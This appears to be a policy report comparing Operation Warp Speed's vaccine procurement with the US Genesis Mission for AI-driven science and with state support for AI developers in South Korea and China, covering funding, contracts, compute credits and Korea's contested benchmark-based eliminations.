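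Funding alone could not secure materials that suppliers had already promised to other buyers. Staff at one plant told GAO that they were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that used to ship within a week. In response, the government used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put national defence orders first. The law-firm note *COVID-19 and the Defense Production Act* explains that "national defence" in the Act also covers space, energy and emergency preparedness.

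The government does this by putting a priority rating on an order. According to FEMA, the federal emergency agency, a company must accept a rated order if it normally sells the product and can meet the delivery terms. It must also reschedule unrated orders that get in the way. Supply Chain Dive reports that refusal is a crime, with a fine of up to $10,000. The Defense Department has two ratings, DO and the higher DX. A company with a rated order can make its own suppliers give it priority. An official quoted by DVIDS, the US military's news service, described tracing the supply chain from the vaccine down to the maker of a custom screw for a machine in the plant.

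All six vaccines received ratings. By December 2020 the government had also rated 18 of the companies' supply contracts.

But a rating only changes who gets scarce material first. Officials told GAO that the vaccine ratings were beginning to crowd out makers of other life-saving medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine. Janssen warned that ratings could also encourage needless stockpiling. HHS blamed the shortages mainly on worldwide demand. The government later withdrew the ratings for Sanofi, AstraZeneca and Novavax but kept them for vaccines already in use in the United States, according to FreightWaves' *US removes Defense Production Act ratings for some vaccines*.

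The Defense Production Act also lets the government pay for new factories, and it protects competitors from antitrust liability when they share information under an approved voluntary agreement. Companies supplying the pandemic response could use such agreements to discuss capacity and shortages (Law360's *How Defense Production Act May Affect Vaccine Supply Chain*). President Trump invoked the same provision for munitions makers in June 2026 (CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, objects that presidents of both parties now use the law to subsidise favoured industries under an ever-expanding definition of defence. The law could plausibly reach AI companies too under such a broad definition.

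### Shared trials and a joint command

Five of the six vaccines were tested through a shared trial network, which the National Institutes of Health built from existing networks, including several it had set up to study HIV. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* (Mena Lora, Long and colleagues, 2023) reports that each company oversaw its own trial and remained legally responsible for it. But the trials used closely matched definitions of illness, similar statistical plans and standardised laboratories. A single board of 11 experts could see the unblinded results of all five trials and respond to safety problems in any of them. Together the trials followed 136,382 people.

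This let researchers combine data from rival companies. *SARS-CoV-2 Viral Load in the Nasopharynx at Time of First Infection*, for example, pools unvaccinated participants from the Moderna, Janssen, AstraZeneca and Novavax trials. Comparing the vaccines was harder because the trials started at different times and their participants were exposed to different variants of the virus. Pfizer, which ran its trial alone, was still the first to finish.

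BARDA, the HHS agency that funds emergency medicines, also tried centrally managed trials that tested several products at once. *Advancing development of medical countermeasures*, written from BARDA's perspective, concludes that working directly with each developer and using its existing staff and facilities was the most successful approach.

Slaoui, a former head of vaccine research at GSK, led the programme's scientific side, and General Gustave Perna of the US Army ran its logistics. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory expansions, and the programme asked for 16 military staff to do quality control at two plants until the plants could hire their own. *Maintaining Warp Speed* reports that vaccine developers preferred this structure to the fragmented one it replaced, because each product had a named leader who could approve the next step and release the money for it.

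Groves had similar powers in the Manhattan Project, but he could also order one method's output to be used in a rival method, which Slaoui and Perna could not do. The government pooled supplies, trial sites and distribution, and owned the doses it bought, while the companies kept their formulas, production know-how and control of their research. Keeping these private mattered less than it might have, because much of the underlying science was already shared. Four of the five vaccines in the common network used the same stabilised form of the spike protein, which came from earlier research on related viruses.

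### What the money bought

Production was the slow part. Slaoui had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, a forecast BioCentury calls roughly ten times too high. By 31 January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million. Output then rose from about 8 million doses a week to 24 million, and the total reached 226 million by the end of March. Distribution also started badly, because states often did not know how many doses would arrive or when.

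By mid-March 2021 the US government had committed at least $20 billion. Of the 1.2 billion doses it had ordered by April, 500 million were from AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, none of which had a Covid-19 vaccine authorised in the United States at the time. These orders look wasteful only in hindsight, because officials could not have known in the summer of 2020 which three companies to leave out, and the contracts let them cancel and pay for work already done.

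The public money probably did more for supply than for the date of the first authorisation. Pfizer's vaccine was authorised first with the least help, which might suggest that the rest of the programme was unnecessary, but Pfizer was a huge company that could afford to lose its investment, and even it had a guaranteed buyer. Moderna's vaccine was authorised a week later, and the company would have struggled to build capacity as quickly with its own money. Without Moderna, the government would have had half as many mRNA doses on order for delivery by the end of May 2021.

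### Patents and secrecy

The companies kept their patents even though taxpayers had carried much of the risk. Officials told GAO that the technology mostly predated the programme and that they knew of no new inventions that would come from the contracts. If so, there were no inventions for the government's usual rights in work it funds to cover. This explanation is incomplete, because a Defense Department research agency had awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million for mRNA work in 2013, and government scientists had contributed to its Covid vaccine. GAO did not independently check the Department's review of who owned what.

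The Department negotiated a fallback clause with every company except Pfizer. If a company went bankrupt or chose to stop making its vaccine, it would have to license the formula and know-how so that someone else could produce it for the government. The clause did not cover production problems, steep price rises on later contracts, or the government wanting a second manufacturer. Officials expected competition between vaccines to restrain prices. This argument was more convincing when there were six candidates than in March 2021, when only three vaccines had authorisation and Janssen was supplying barely a million doses a week. Officials had a stronger argument that a licence is of little use without a factory and people who know the process, so buying more from another company might be quicker.

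The deals were hard to examine. About $8.8 billion of the first $13 billion went through "other transaction agreements", which let the two sides tailor terms to each project. GAO could not find two announced distribution awards in the federal spending database. HHS put the Pfizer and Janssen contracts in its freedom-of-information library (*Operation Warp Speed FOIA Records*), and the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International has posted Moderna's contract with the Department of Defense (2021). Flexible terms saved time, and companies have legitimate trade secrets, but neither justifies hiding what the public paid and what it got. The science was much more open. Companies published their trial protocols, and regulators' advisers discussed the results in public.

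### What has no match in AI

Operation Warp Speed could pay for success because everyone agreed that success meant doses of a vaccine against one virus. To order AGI in advance, a government would have to define what it was buying, and the companies trying to build AGI do not agree on a definition. It could write an advance contract for something narrower, such as a system that finds security flaws in a particular kind of software.

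The Food and Drug Administration also judged the vaccines independently. It wanted a vaccine to prevent at least half of symptomatic cases, with statistical confidence that the true figure was above 30%, and it examined safety too. Pfizer's payment depended on the agency's decision. No regulator certifies AI models as capable and safe enough for a government to pay billions of dollars for them. Developers can also train models to do well on a known test, whereas a vaccine maker cannot change how the virus behaves in a trial.

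Finally, the programme could end once there was enough vaccine for every American adult, because the emergency job was then largely done. Officials expected this by the end of May 2021. AI developers replace their best models every few months, so a government that started buying on these terms would have no obvious point to stop. Even for vaccines, the end date had a drawback. *Maintaining Warp Speed* criticises the programme for being temporary and specific to Covid, because it moved on to buying and distributing doses without preparing for the next disease.

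## The Genesis Mission: US national laboratories and AI companies since 2025

The nearest American equivalent of a national AI programme began on 24 November 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14363. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), aims to speed up scientific research with AI and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. The comparison is misleading in one important way, because the Manhattan Project set out to build a new technology, while the Genesis Mission mostly applies AI that companies have already built to problems such as fusion power, new materials and the electricity grid. The order does not merge the frontier developers or dictate what they train. OpenAI, Google and their rivals take part as suppliers and donors, and they still compete with one another.

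### One platform for 17 laboratories

The Department of Energy's supercomputers, X-ray sources, particle accelerators and decades of experimental data are spread across 17 national laboratories with different specialities. The order told the energy secretary, Chris Wright, to connect these resources in an "American Science and Security Platform". The platform would also include commercial cloud computing, AI models trained for particular sciences, and robotic laboratories. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, would use all of these together. An agent might propose a battery material, simulate it on a supercomputer, have a robot make it and use the result to choose the next candidate.

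Oak Ridge leads the work on connecting the computers and instruments. Gina Tourassi, who runs computing there, said that "we do not dictate how science is done" (GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026)). Scientists therefore share equipment and data through the platform but still make most research decisions themselves.

Command over the Mission is fairly weak too. Wright sets priorities inside the Department of Energy, whose under secretary for science, Darío Gil, directs the Mission. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, coordinates the other agencies. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) points out that an executive order cannot create money or legal powers, and that this one gives specific tasks only to the Department of Energy. Groves had a wartime budget and priority ratings behind every decision,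 whereas Kratsios has to persuade agencies whose budgets Congress sets.

The order gave the Department 60 days to send Kratsios at least 20 scientific challenges, and gave Kratsios another 30 days to review them. The Department published 26 challenges on 12 February 2026, 80 days after the order, according to *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026), so this step was probably on time. The Department also had 90 days to identify available computing power, 120 days to choose the first datasets and models, and 240 days to review robotic laboratories. The order did not require it to publish any of this, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it met these deadlines.

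The most important deadline was day 270, 21 August, by which the Department was to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge. It presented the platform a month early, at a summit in Washington on 22 July. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that, after several delays and false starts, the audience saw a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of them. The video described a gateway through which researchers could choose a commercial AI model and start work without arranging a purchase. Laboratories, universities and companies would reach the whole platform through a single login, which Tourassi said had taken months of technical and administrative work. The video is weak evidence that the platform was ready, and one national laboratory's director spoke of using it "as it emerges".

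### Terms for outside partners

The order required the Department to work with companies through CRADAs, user facilities and other agreements, and to write standard contracts for sharing data and models. The Department also had to decide who would own, license and sell the resulting inventions, including any that came from experiments directed by an AI system. Those AI-directed inventions are an awkward case because American patent law recognises only human inventors. Outside users would need vetting and would have to follow rules on classified information, privacy and exports.

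The order set no dates for these tasks. *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), a set of Department of Energy slides, shows that a group of experts was still devising the vetting plan in late March 2026. The Mission seems to have kept close to older practice on ownership. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026) reports that teams typically keep their inventions and the government gets rights to use them. A frontier developer can join on these terms without revealing how it trains its models.

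### From memorandums to awards

In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced the first funding to build the platform, more than $320 million (*Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025). Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that most of it was for projects at national laboratories.

Eight days later, the Department of Energy announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD among them. Of the five frontier developers with the most compute, only Meta is missing. The signatories had either answered a public request for information or already had projects with the laboratories, so signing committed them to much less than joining Sematech committed its members to.

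In February 2026 the Department of Energy set up the Genesis Mission Consortium. TechWerx, an intermediary run by the research institute RTI International, administers it. According to the department's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026), the consortium helps members find partners and respond to funding calls, and runs working groups on subjects such as data standards and robotics. It is much looser than Sematech, whose members paid dues and directed a joint research programme.

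The Department then offered $293 million for research teams. A small team could win $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to test whether AI improved a particular piece of research. A large team could win $6 million to $15 million over three years, but had to include a company. The Department received more than 5,000 applications and chose 278 on 22 July. Universities led 168 of these, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. Companies were much more common as partners than as leaders, with 157 partnering compared with 142 universities, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

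All but one of these awards were small. The exception was $60 million over three years for Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory to design, build and run nuclear reactors using AI. It aims to make the work at least twice as fast and to cut operating costs by more than half. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese commentary that cites *Science* magazine, reports that industry is to contribute more than $200 million, over three times the federal award. The companies presumably expect to sell reactors, which gives them more reason to share costs than firms would have in a field like particle physics.

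In October the Department announced 12 more large awards, worth $159 million, and six small ones, and put the first year's total at 297 projects (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026)). One of the large projects, led by the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, will build a detailed computer simulation of a fusion device. UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million* puts the Department's total spending in the programme's first year at $434 million.

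Other agencies joined at the July summit. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes research awards, funding calls, datasets and facilities contributed by more than 15 of them. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, will combine patients' health records and genetic data with the Department of Energy's supercomputers to train models that detect disease earlier. Few companies could assemble such data themselves, so data is probably the most valuable thing the government can offer.

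The $5 billion includes money that agencies expect to spend later. The Defense Department planned to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at universities, announced over $400 million for 20 test beds and $100 million to prepare datasets.

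### What a credit is worth

Companies have given the Mission mostly services. By July, members of the consortium had promised more than $800 million in computing, access to AI models, expertise and some direct funding. The Department of Energy (2026) did not say in its announcement how much of this was cash. In October, eleven partners committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*).

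A compute credit lets the recipient use a company's service up to a stated value, typically at the company's own prices. Suppose a company gives a laboratory $10 million of credits for a service that costs $4 million to provide. The gift costs the company less than $4 million if its computers would otherwise have stood idle, and more if it has to turn away paying customers. If the laboratory would have bought $3 million of the service anyway, it saves $3 million in cash. The other $7 million of credits is worth less to the laboratory than the same amount in cash, which it could spend on salaries or a rival's cheaper model.

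The $2.4 billion therefore probably overstates what the companies are giving up and what scientists are gaining. Credits can also bring the companies future business, because a team that builds its research around one company's tools may keep paying for them. But these projects do need computing, and credits let the Department offer far more of it than Congress has funded.

### Supercomputers built with Nvidia, Oracle and AMD

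The laboratories' existing supercomputers mostly run simulations, which need very precise arithmetic. AI usually runs faster on chips that do less precise arithmetic. Gil wants new AI supercomputers to complement the older machines, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026).

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, is working with Nvidia and Oracle on two machines, Solstice and Equinox. Oak Ridge is working with AMD on two more, Lux and Discovery. The Department's slides describe Lux, Solstice and Equinox as partnerships with the companies, and Discovery as the next in Oak Ridge's regular series of large supercomputers.

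Lux is the clearest example of the new approach. Oak Ridge leases and operates the machine, and provides the building, power and cooling. This almost reverses the wartime arrangement at Hanford, where the government owned everything and DuPont ran it. Leasing lets a laboratory avoid paying the full price at once and owning chips that quickly go out of date. But the laboratory may have no machine once the lease ends, and a company with other customers could ask for a higher rent.

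Tourassi called Lux "a true co-investment model" but did not give AMD's share of the cost or say whether AMD gets time on the machine in return. The division of time matters because if a company can use a machine at a public site for its own products, the government is subsidising the company as well as receiving help from it. Nvidia's Ian Buck described the new machines at Argonne as a resource for all of the laboratory's scientists.

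Wright has praised these partnerships because the Department doesn't "go through a long process" but simply makes a deal that works for both sides. This is faster, and two laboratories working with different chipmakers should leave the government less dependent on either one. But a long process often lets an agency find out whether another company would offer better terms, and a quick deal favours companies that officials already know.

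### Four hours of private spending

In the third quarter of 2026, the five American hyperscalers were investing at a rate of more than $900 billion a year. At that rate, they invest as much as the Department's $434 million in about four hours, and as much as the whole federal commitment of $5 billion in about two days.

This comparison makes the Mission look smaller than it is, because the laboratories already have buildings, staff and instruments that cost far more than $5 billion. The Mission can also use the companies' models without matching their spending. But a programme of this size could not overtake the frontier developers in computing power. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, suggests that the Department may be more useful as a coordinator that takes on risks companies avoid.

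For fiscal 2027 the White House requested $1.2 billion for a new Energy Department office for AI and quantum computing, which would have supported the Mission and its new supercomputers. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft in November capped funding for Genesis-related work at about $467.8 million, and a stopgap law kept the Department at the previous year's funding until 11 December. Gil said "we are limited by funding" in an interview for FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

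### The National AI Research Resource

Academics who need computing power for AI research have a separate, older programme. In January 2023 a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource costing $2.6 billion over six years, because universities could no longer afford the equipment that companies used. NSF started a much smaller pilot a year later, to which other agencies and companies contributed computing time, models and data. In 2025 NSF invited bids to run an operations centre that would turn the pilot into a lasting service.

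Both programmes give scientists access to public computers and donated commercial services. The Genesis Mission is organised around national challenges and the Department of Energy's laboratories. The Research Resource is more open to a professor with an unusual idea, including one who wants to study AI or check a company's claims about its models.

It also depends on the NSF, whose budget the White House has proposed cutting by 55% (Liu 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). A cut that large would probably hurt university research far more than donated computing could help it, because computing credits do not pay for students or laboratory supplies.

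### Dependence on suppliers

A scientist who relies on a commercial model can lose access to it for reasons unrelated to science. In late February 2026 Anthropic had a dispute with the Defense Department, and the administration banned the company's technology across the government. By March Anthropic was no longer on the Mission's list of collaborators. The Department of Energy was reviewing every contract and use of Anthropic's products, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*. By October Anthropic was again among the companies pledging support.

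The Department has tried to limit the damage that losing one supplier could do. It promised in December 2025 that products made for the Mission would be "architecture-agnostic", meaning not tied to one type of hardware or system. The platform's gateway also offers several models, which makes switching easier. However, a team may still have to repeat its tests with the new model, and the government would still depend on commercial developers as a group.

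IFP worries more about what companies take out of the partnership. Consortium members contribute computing power or expertise in exchange for access to the Department's data, facilities and scientists. IFP wants agreements that let federally funded scientists learn from industry, rather than just passing public money and knowledge to companies. Celera used the public genome data while restricting access to its own, and an AI company could do something similar with scientific data. IFP suggests that the platform could give each partner access only to certain data or models. It also sees a case for the Mission to train new models itself if the Mission makes them freely available or can use knowledge that only the laboratories have.

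### Money from other research

According to IFP, most of the Department's early spending on the Mission came from its ordinary budget, including money that laboratory directors would otherwise have spent on other projects of their choice. The 2025 budget law added $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency. Much of the Mission is therefore existing research with more AI in it.

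Gil rejected reports that the office was diverting research funds to the Mission, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). Funding for the Department's Office of Science, the main federal sponsor of physics research, rose to $8.4 billion in 2026, according to Black Engineer's *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* (2026). But this increase doesn't show that researchers outside AI have kept their share.

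### Nine months to show results

Scientists have also objected that nine months is too short for basic research and that teams will choose work that looks good quickly. The Department decides after about six months whether a small project can compete for a large award, and the director of Oak Ridge expects only about one in ten to advance. The original deadline for these follow-up proposals was 17 December 2026, less than five months after the Department announced the winners, though the Department warned that the date might change. The law firm Husch Blackwell, in *The DOE Genesis Mission $293 Million Funding Opportunity*, also reads the funding call as favouring near-term use over exploratory research.

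The Department can reply that small teams only have to show promise, and that large awards last three years. Nelson's argument for parallel projects supports this. One large award costs as much as 8 to 30 small ones, so it makes sense to try many ideas cheaply when nobody knows where AI will help. Japan's Fifth Generation project, by contrast, had a ten-year plan that was hard to change. But cheap trials are useful only if they measure the right thing, and a slow line of research may look like a failure after six months. In October the Department started a "Golden Ticket" pilot, which gives reviewers more freedom to back risky ideas (Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026)).

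More broadly, IFP argues that the Mission is trying to do too much. The Manhattan Project had one goal, whereas the Mission began with 26 challenges and by July had 33, in addition to building the platform. IFP recommends choosing a few with measurable outcomes, though it admits that laboratories left out would complain and that their members of Congress might oppose the funding. Gil and the laboratory directors have declined to judge the Mission by any single breakthrough. A long list attracts more supporters, but it also makes success easier to claim, because some of the 33 challenges are likely to go well whatever the Mission does.

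### Results after one year

The Mission's official goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Gil applies this goal to the roughly $1 trillion that the country spends on research each year, most of which the Department does not control. Productivity is hard to measure because counting papers or patents would reward quantity, and the value of a discovery may not be clear for decades.

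So far the Department has mostly measured activity. Gil's anniversary letter in November 2026 listed 297 teams at 369 institutions. Laboratory teams have also prepared hundreds of datasets for AI, which is slow work that other projects can build on. Gil said that a huge amount remained to be done and that many instruments still needed upgrading. The small projects began only in the second half of 2026, so it is too early to expect much from them.

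Some challenges have targets that outsiders could check. For example, the electricity grid challenge aims to make planning and operating decisions 20 to 100 times faster and to improve cost and reliability by up to 10%. In October the Department launched an initiative in metascience, the study of how science works, to support the doubling goal. Showing that the Mission had caused an improvement would require comparing the chosen teams with similar ones that did not get an award. The more than 4,700 rejected applications should include many such teams.

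## State support for rival AI developers in South Korea, China and the European Union

The Genesis Mission mostly applies existing AI models to science. Governments whose companies own far fewer chips than the American hyperscalers have a more basic worry, that their own developers may not keep up at all. South Korea, China and the European Union (EU) all spend public money on competing developers. South Korea has run the most explicit contest, but its government began to doubt the contest's design in 2026.

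### South Korea picks five teams

In June 2025 South Korea's science ministry launched a competition to build a national *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model that other software can build on. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Fifteen groups applied, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea’s sovereign AI push stumbles over ‘from scratch’ rule*, and in August the ministry chose five. Their leaders were Naver Cloud, part of the country's main search company; the mobile operator SK Telecom; LG AI Research; NC AI, which grew out of a video-game company; and the start-up Upstage. The ministry planned to review the groups every six months and drop one at a time until two remained.

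The state lent the teams chips and paid for data and some staff. Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs* puts the cost of renting 1,000 chips for one team at 31 billion won (about $23 million) for the second half of 2025. The teams also got shared training data worth 10 billion won, and each received 2.8 billion won to build its own datasets. Only Upstage asked for help with hiring.

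The ministry had picked SK Telecom and Naver to supply the project's chips, so they leased computing power to the programme while competing in it. They could not claim public chips themselves until the second half of 2026.

### The first review and the "from scratch" rule

On 15 January 2026 the ministry eliminated two teams instead of one. It eliminated NC AI because the team's model performed poorly. Naver's model scored well on performance and usability, but the ministry eliminated the team because the model's vision encoder, the component that turns images into numbers a model can process, used weights that the Chinese company Alibaba had trained and published.

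The ministry let teams borrow an open design but required them to reset the weights and train them themselves. This was meant to ensure that the whole model was Korean and to prevent licence disputes with foreign owners. Naver answered that it had built the rest of the model and could replace the encoder whenever it liked. Other engineers pointed out that nearly everyone reuses open components because it is faster and more reliable, and some observers wondered whether an American encoder would have caused the same controversy. South Korea was also short of chips, and the rule made teams use computing time to remake parts that anyone could download.

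The ministry had one team fewer than planned, so it opened an extra place, which its original rules had not provided for. Two start-ups applied, according to Asia Business Daily's *Motif And Trillion Labs Apply For Additional Call For 'National AI' Project*. Motif Technologies won the place and received the equivalent of 768 Nvidia B200 chips. Its development period ran one month behind the other teams' so that it would also have six months.

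### The best model on the benchmark goes out

The second review, in August 2026, caused a bigger argument. The ministry gave up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for the opinions of ten outside experts and 25 for user tests. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 depended on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international score that combines many tests, and 15 on a Korean government agency's tests of reliability, Korean language and other skills. The scores below come from 세계일보's *벤치마크 1위 모티프, '독파모' 탈락… “평가 기준 공개하라* and 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*. The index values in the first column come from Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*.

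| Team | Index value | Index points (of 25) | Korean tests (of 15) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif's model ranked tenth in the world on the index and first among models from outside the United States and China, but Motif was the team eliminated. It complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index shrank to about four points in the contest.

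The arithmetic supports the complaint. The ministry's points are roughly the index value divided by four, so only a model that scored 100 would get all 25 points. No model is close to that, so the teams' points were bunched together. If the ministry had given the best entrant all 25 points and the others a proportional share, Motif would have finished a little over a point ahead of LG, and LG would have been eliminated and lost its chips instead of Motif.

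The user tests mattered just as much, because Motif scored 4.8 points lower than LG on them and finished only 3.2 points behind overall. Motif wanted to know whether the testers, 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public, could see which company had made each model. That was a fair question from a start-up competing with LG and SK Telecom, two of the best-known brands in South Korea.

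The ministry defended itself by saying that it wanted models people would use and that the teams had accepted the criteria beforehand. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*, reports that officials praised Upstage for putting its model into the internet portal Daum and for working with a Korean chipmaker. It is sensible for an industrial policy to reward these things, but doing so favours companies that already have customers. At first the ministry published only the highest and average marks. It released the full results on 27 August, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed.

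The three remaining developers each received about 1,000 B200 chips for the second half of the year, up from about 768. In November LG released K-EXAONE 2.5, an improved version of the model that had come last on the benchmarks in August. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026) reports that its overall performance on 24 benchmarks had risen by more than 70% in eight weeks. It scored 74.6 on a test of automating office tasks, almost level with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. However, that is DeepSeek's lightweight model, and K-EXAONE 2.5 was still about five points behind another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, on a software test (이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*). LG had also cut the number of languages the model supported from ten to two.

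LG's jump is the best argument against frequent eliminations. A team's rank in one month is a poor predictor of its rank in the next. A government that drops a team at every review will therefore sometimes drop one that was about to improve, as it would have dropped Livermore in 1953 and 1954.

### From a contest to a shared project

By then the government had started to question the contest itself. Officials thought the nature of the gap between Korean models and the most advanced ones had changed after Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. In August the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, asked whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier still made sense when AI changed every three to six months. The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026) reports that at the end of September the ministry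 had not decided whether to end the contest, although Bae insisted it would continue.

In October the ministry decided to run two programmes. The contest will continue, with two finalists due in February 2027, and will focus on models for industry and public services. A separate frontier project is to start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state money. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, breaks this down into 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data. The state would invest by buying shares, so the public could receive part of any profits, and companies would have to match its money. One option is a joint company that includes several of the country's leading developers.

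Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said the ministry had asked the contestants and outside experts whether giving each company more chips would close the gap. They agreed that the country had to concentrate its resources. The contestants had a stake in that answer, since they might get a share of a much larger sum. But simple arithmetic supports it, because 10,000 chips split among several teams cannot support a training run as large as 10,000 chips together can. Ryu called equal competition with the American giants unrealistic and said the aim was to get close to China's best models, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*.

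The ministry first considered giving the frontier work to the contest's two finalists. Bae told parliament on 23 October that raising their support from about 1,000 chips to more than 10,000 would have looked like favouritism, so the ministry chose an open call (이 (2026), in *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다*). An opposition lawmaker worried that private investors might add 11 trillion won and create a 16-trillion-won company with a privileged position. Bae replied that he had not yet decided on a joint company or the size of the public stake. 조 and 민 (2026), in *논란 이어진 ‘국대 AI’ 판 바꾼다…탈락 기업의 낙인효과만 남을까*, report that start-ups fear large companies with capital and data centres will dominate the joint company and leave them out. They also report that elimination stigmatised good companies and hurt their share prices, which Ryu has admitted.

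Running both programmes may waste money. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that anyone will choose the contest's models once a stronger Korean one exists, and Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warns against paying twice for the same data (Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Bae answers that many factories and offices need something cheaper, faster and more specialised than a frontier model. That may be right, but companies can often make a small model from a large one, so this need doesn't obviously justify two separate programmes.

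On 2 December 2026 South Korea's parliament passed a 2027 budget that gives the science ministry 9.4 trillion won for AI, including 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent (The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026)). In 김 (2026), *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*, the computer scientist Ko Byoung-chul urges the government to become the first customer for Korean AI services and to build as few public chatbots of its own as possible. The American government helped its chipmakers in much the same way in the 1960s, by buying their chips.

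So far South Korea has pooled the money for chips and some training data. The teams have not shared their researchers, methods, models or customers, except that LG has published the weights of K-EXAONE 2.0. The frontier project could also pool ownership and control, but the government has not yet chosen who will take part.

### How China steers its developers

China has stronger developers than South Korea and has not tried to pick two winners. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu compete for users and researchers, and all four have published the weights of important models. Rivals can therefore study and build on those models, but not on the failed experiments behind them.

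The Chinese state supports several laboratories of its own, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. They publish models and datasets, but the experience they give researchers may matter more. Tang Jie, who led the Beijing academy's large Wu Dao model in 2021, is a founder of Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who also worked on Wu Dao, founded Moonshot. Both took experience from a public project to competing companies, much as engineers returned to their employers after Japan's VLSI project.

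China's third national chip fund began in May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and a national AI fund followed in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. Registered capital is what shareholders have promised to pay in, often over years, so these figures overstate what the funds had spent when they began. Cities add their own support. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 1 billion yuan of subsidies for AI companies, including 600 million yuan for compute vouchers, which let companies decide for themselves what to train.

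The government exerts firmer control over which chips AI developers may buy, though this control does not extend to what they research. In 2025 officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules, and then told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia model. This gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a more certain market. Much of the burden falls on AI developers, who have to adapt their software to chips that are often slower and harder to use.

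### Idle data centres

China has also tried to coordinate where data centres are built. A plan called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", approved in full in 2022, set up eight national hubs so that data centres could use cheap land and electricity in the west to serve customers in the east. After ChatGPT was released, local governments and investors rushed to build AI data centres, and many then struggled to find customers. Chinese media reports in early 2025 suggested that as much as 80% of the newly built computing capacity was idle. This figure is rough and probably doesn't apply to the big technology companies' own sites.

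China's idle machines were partly a result of central planning. The central government had made computing power a priority, and local officials, who compete with one another for investment and promotion, all responded at once. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The waste is therefore weaker evidence for central coordination than it first appears, although a planner who could see every project might have stopped provinces from building more data centres than they needed.

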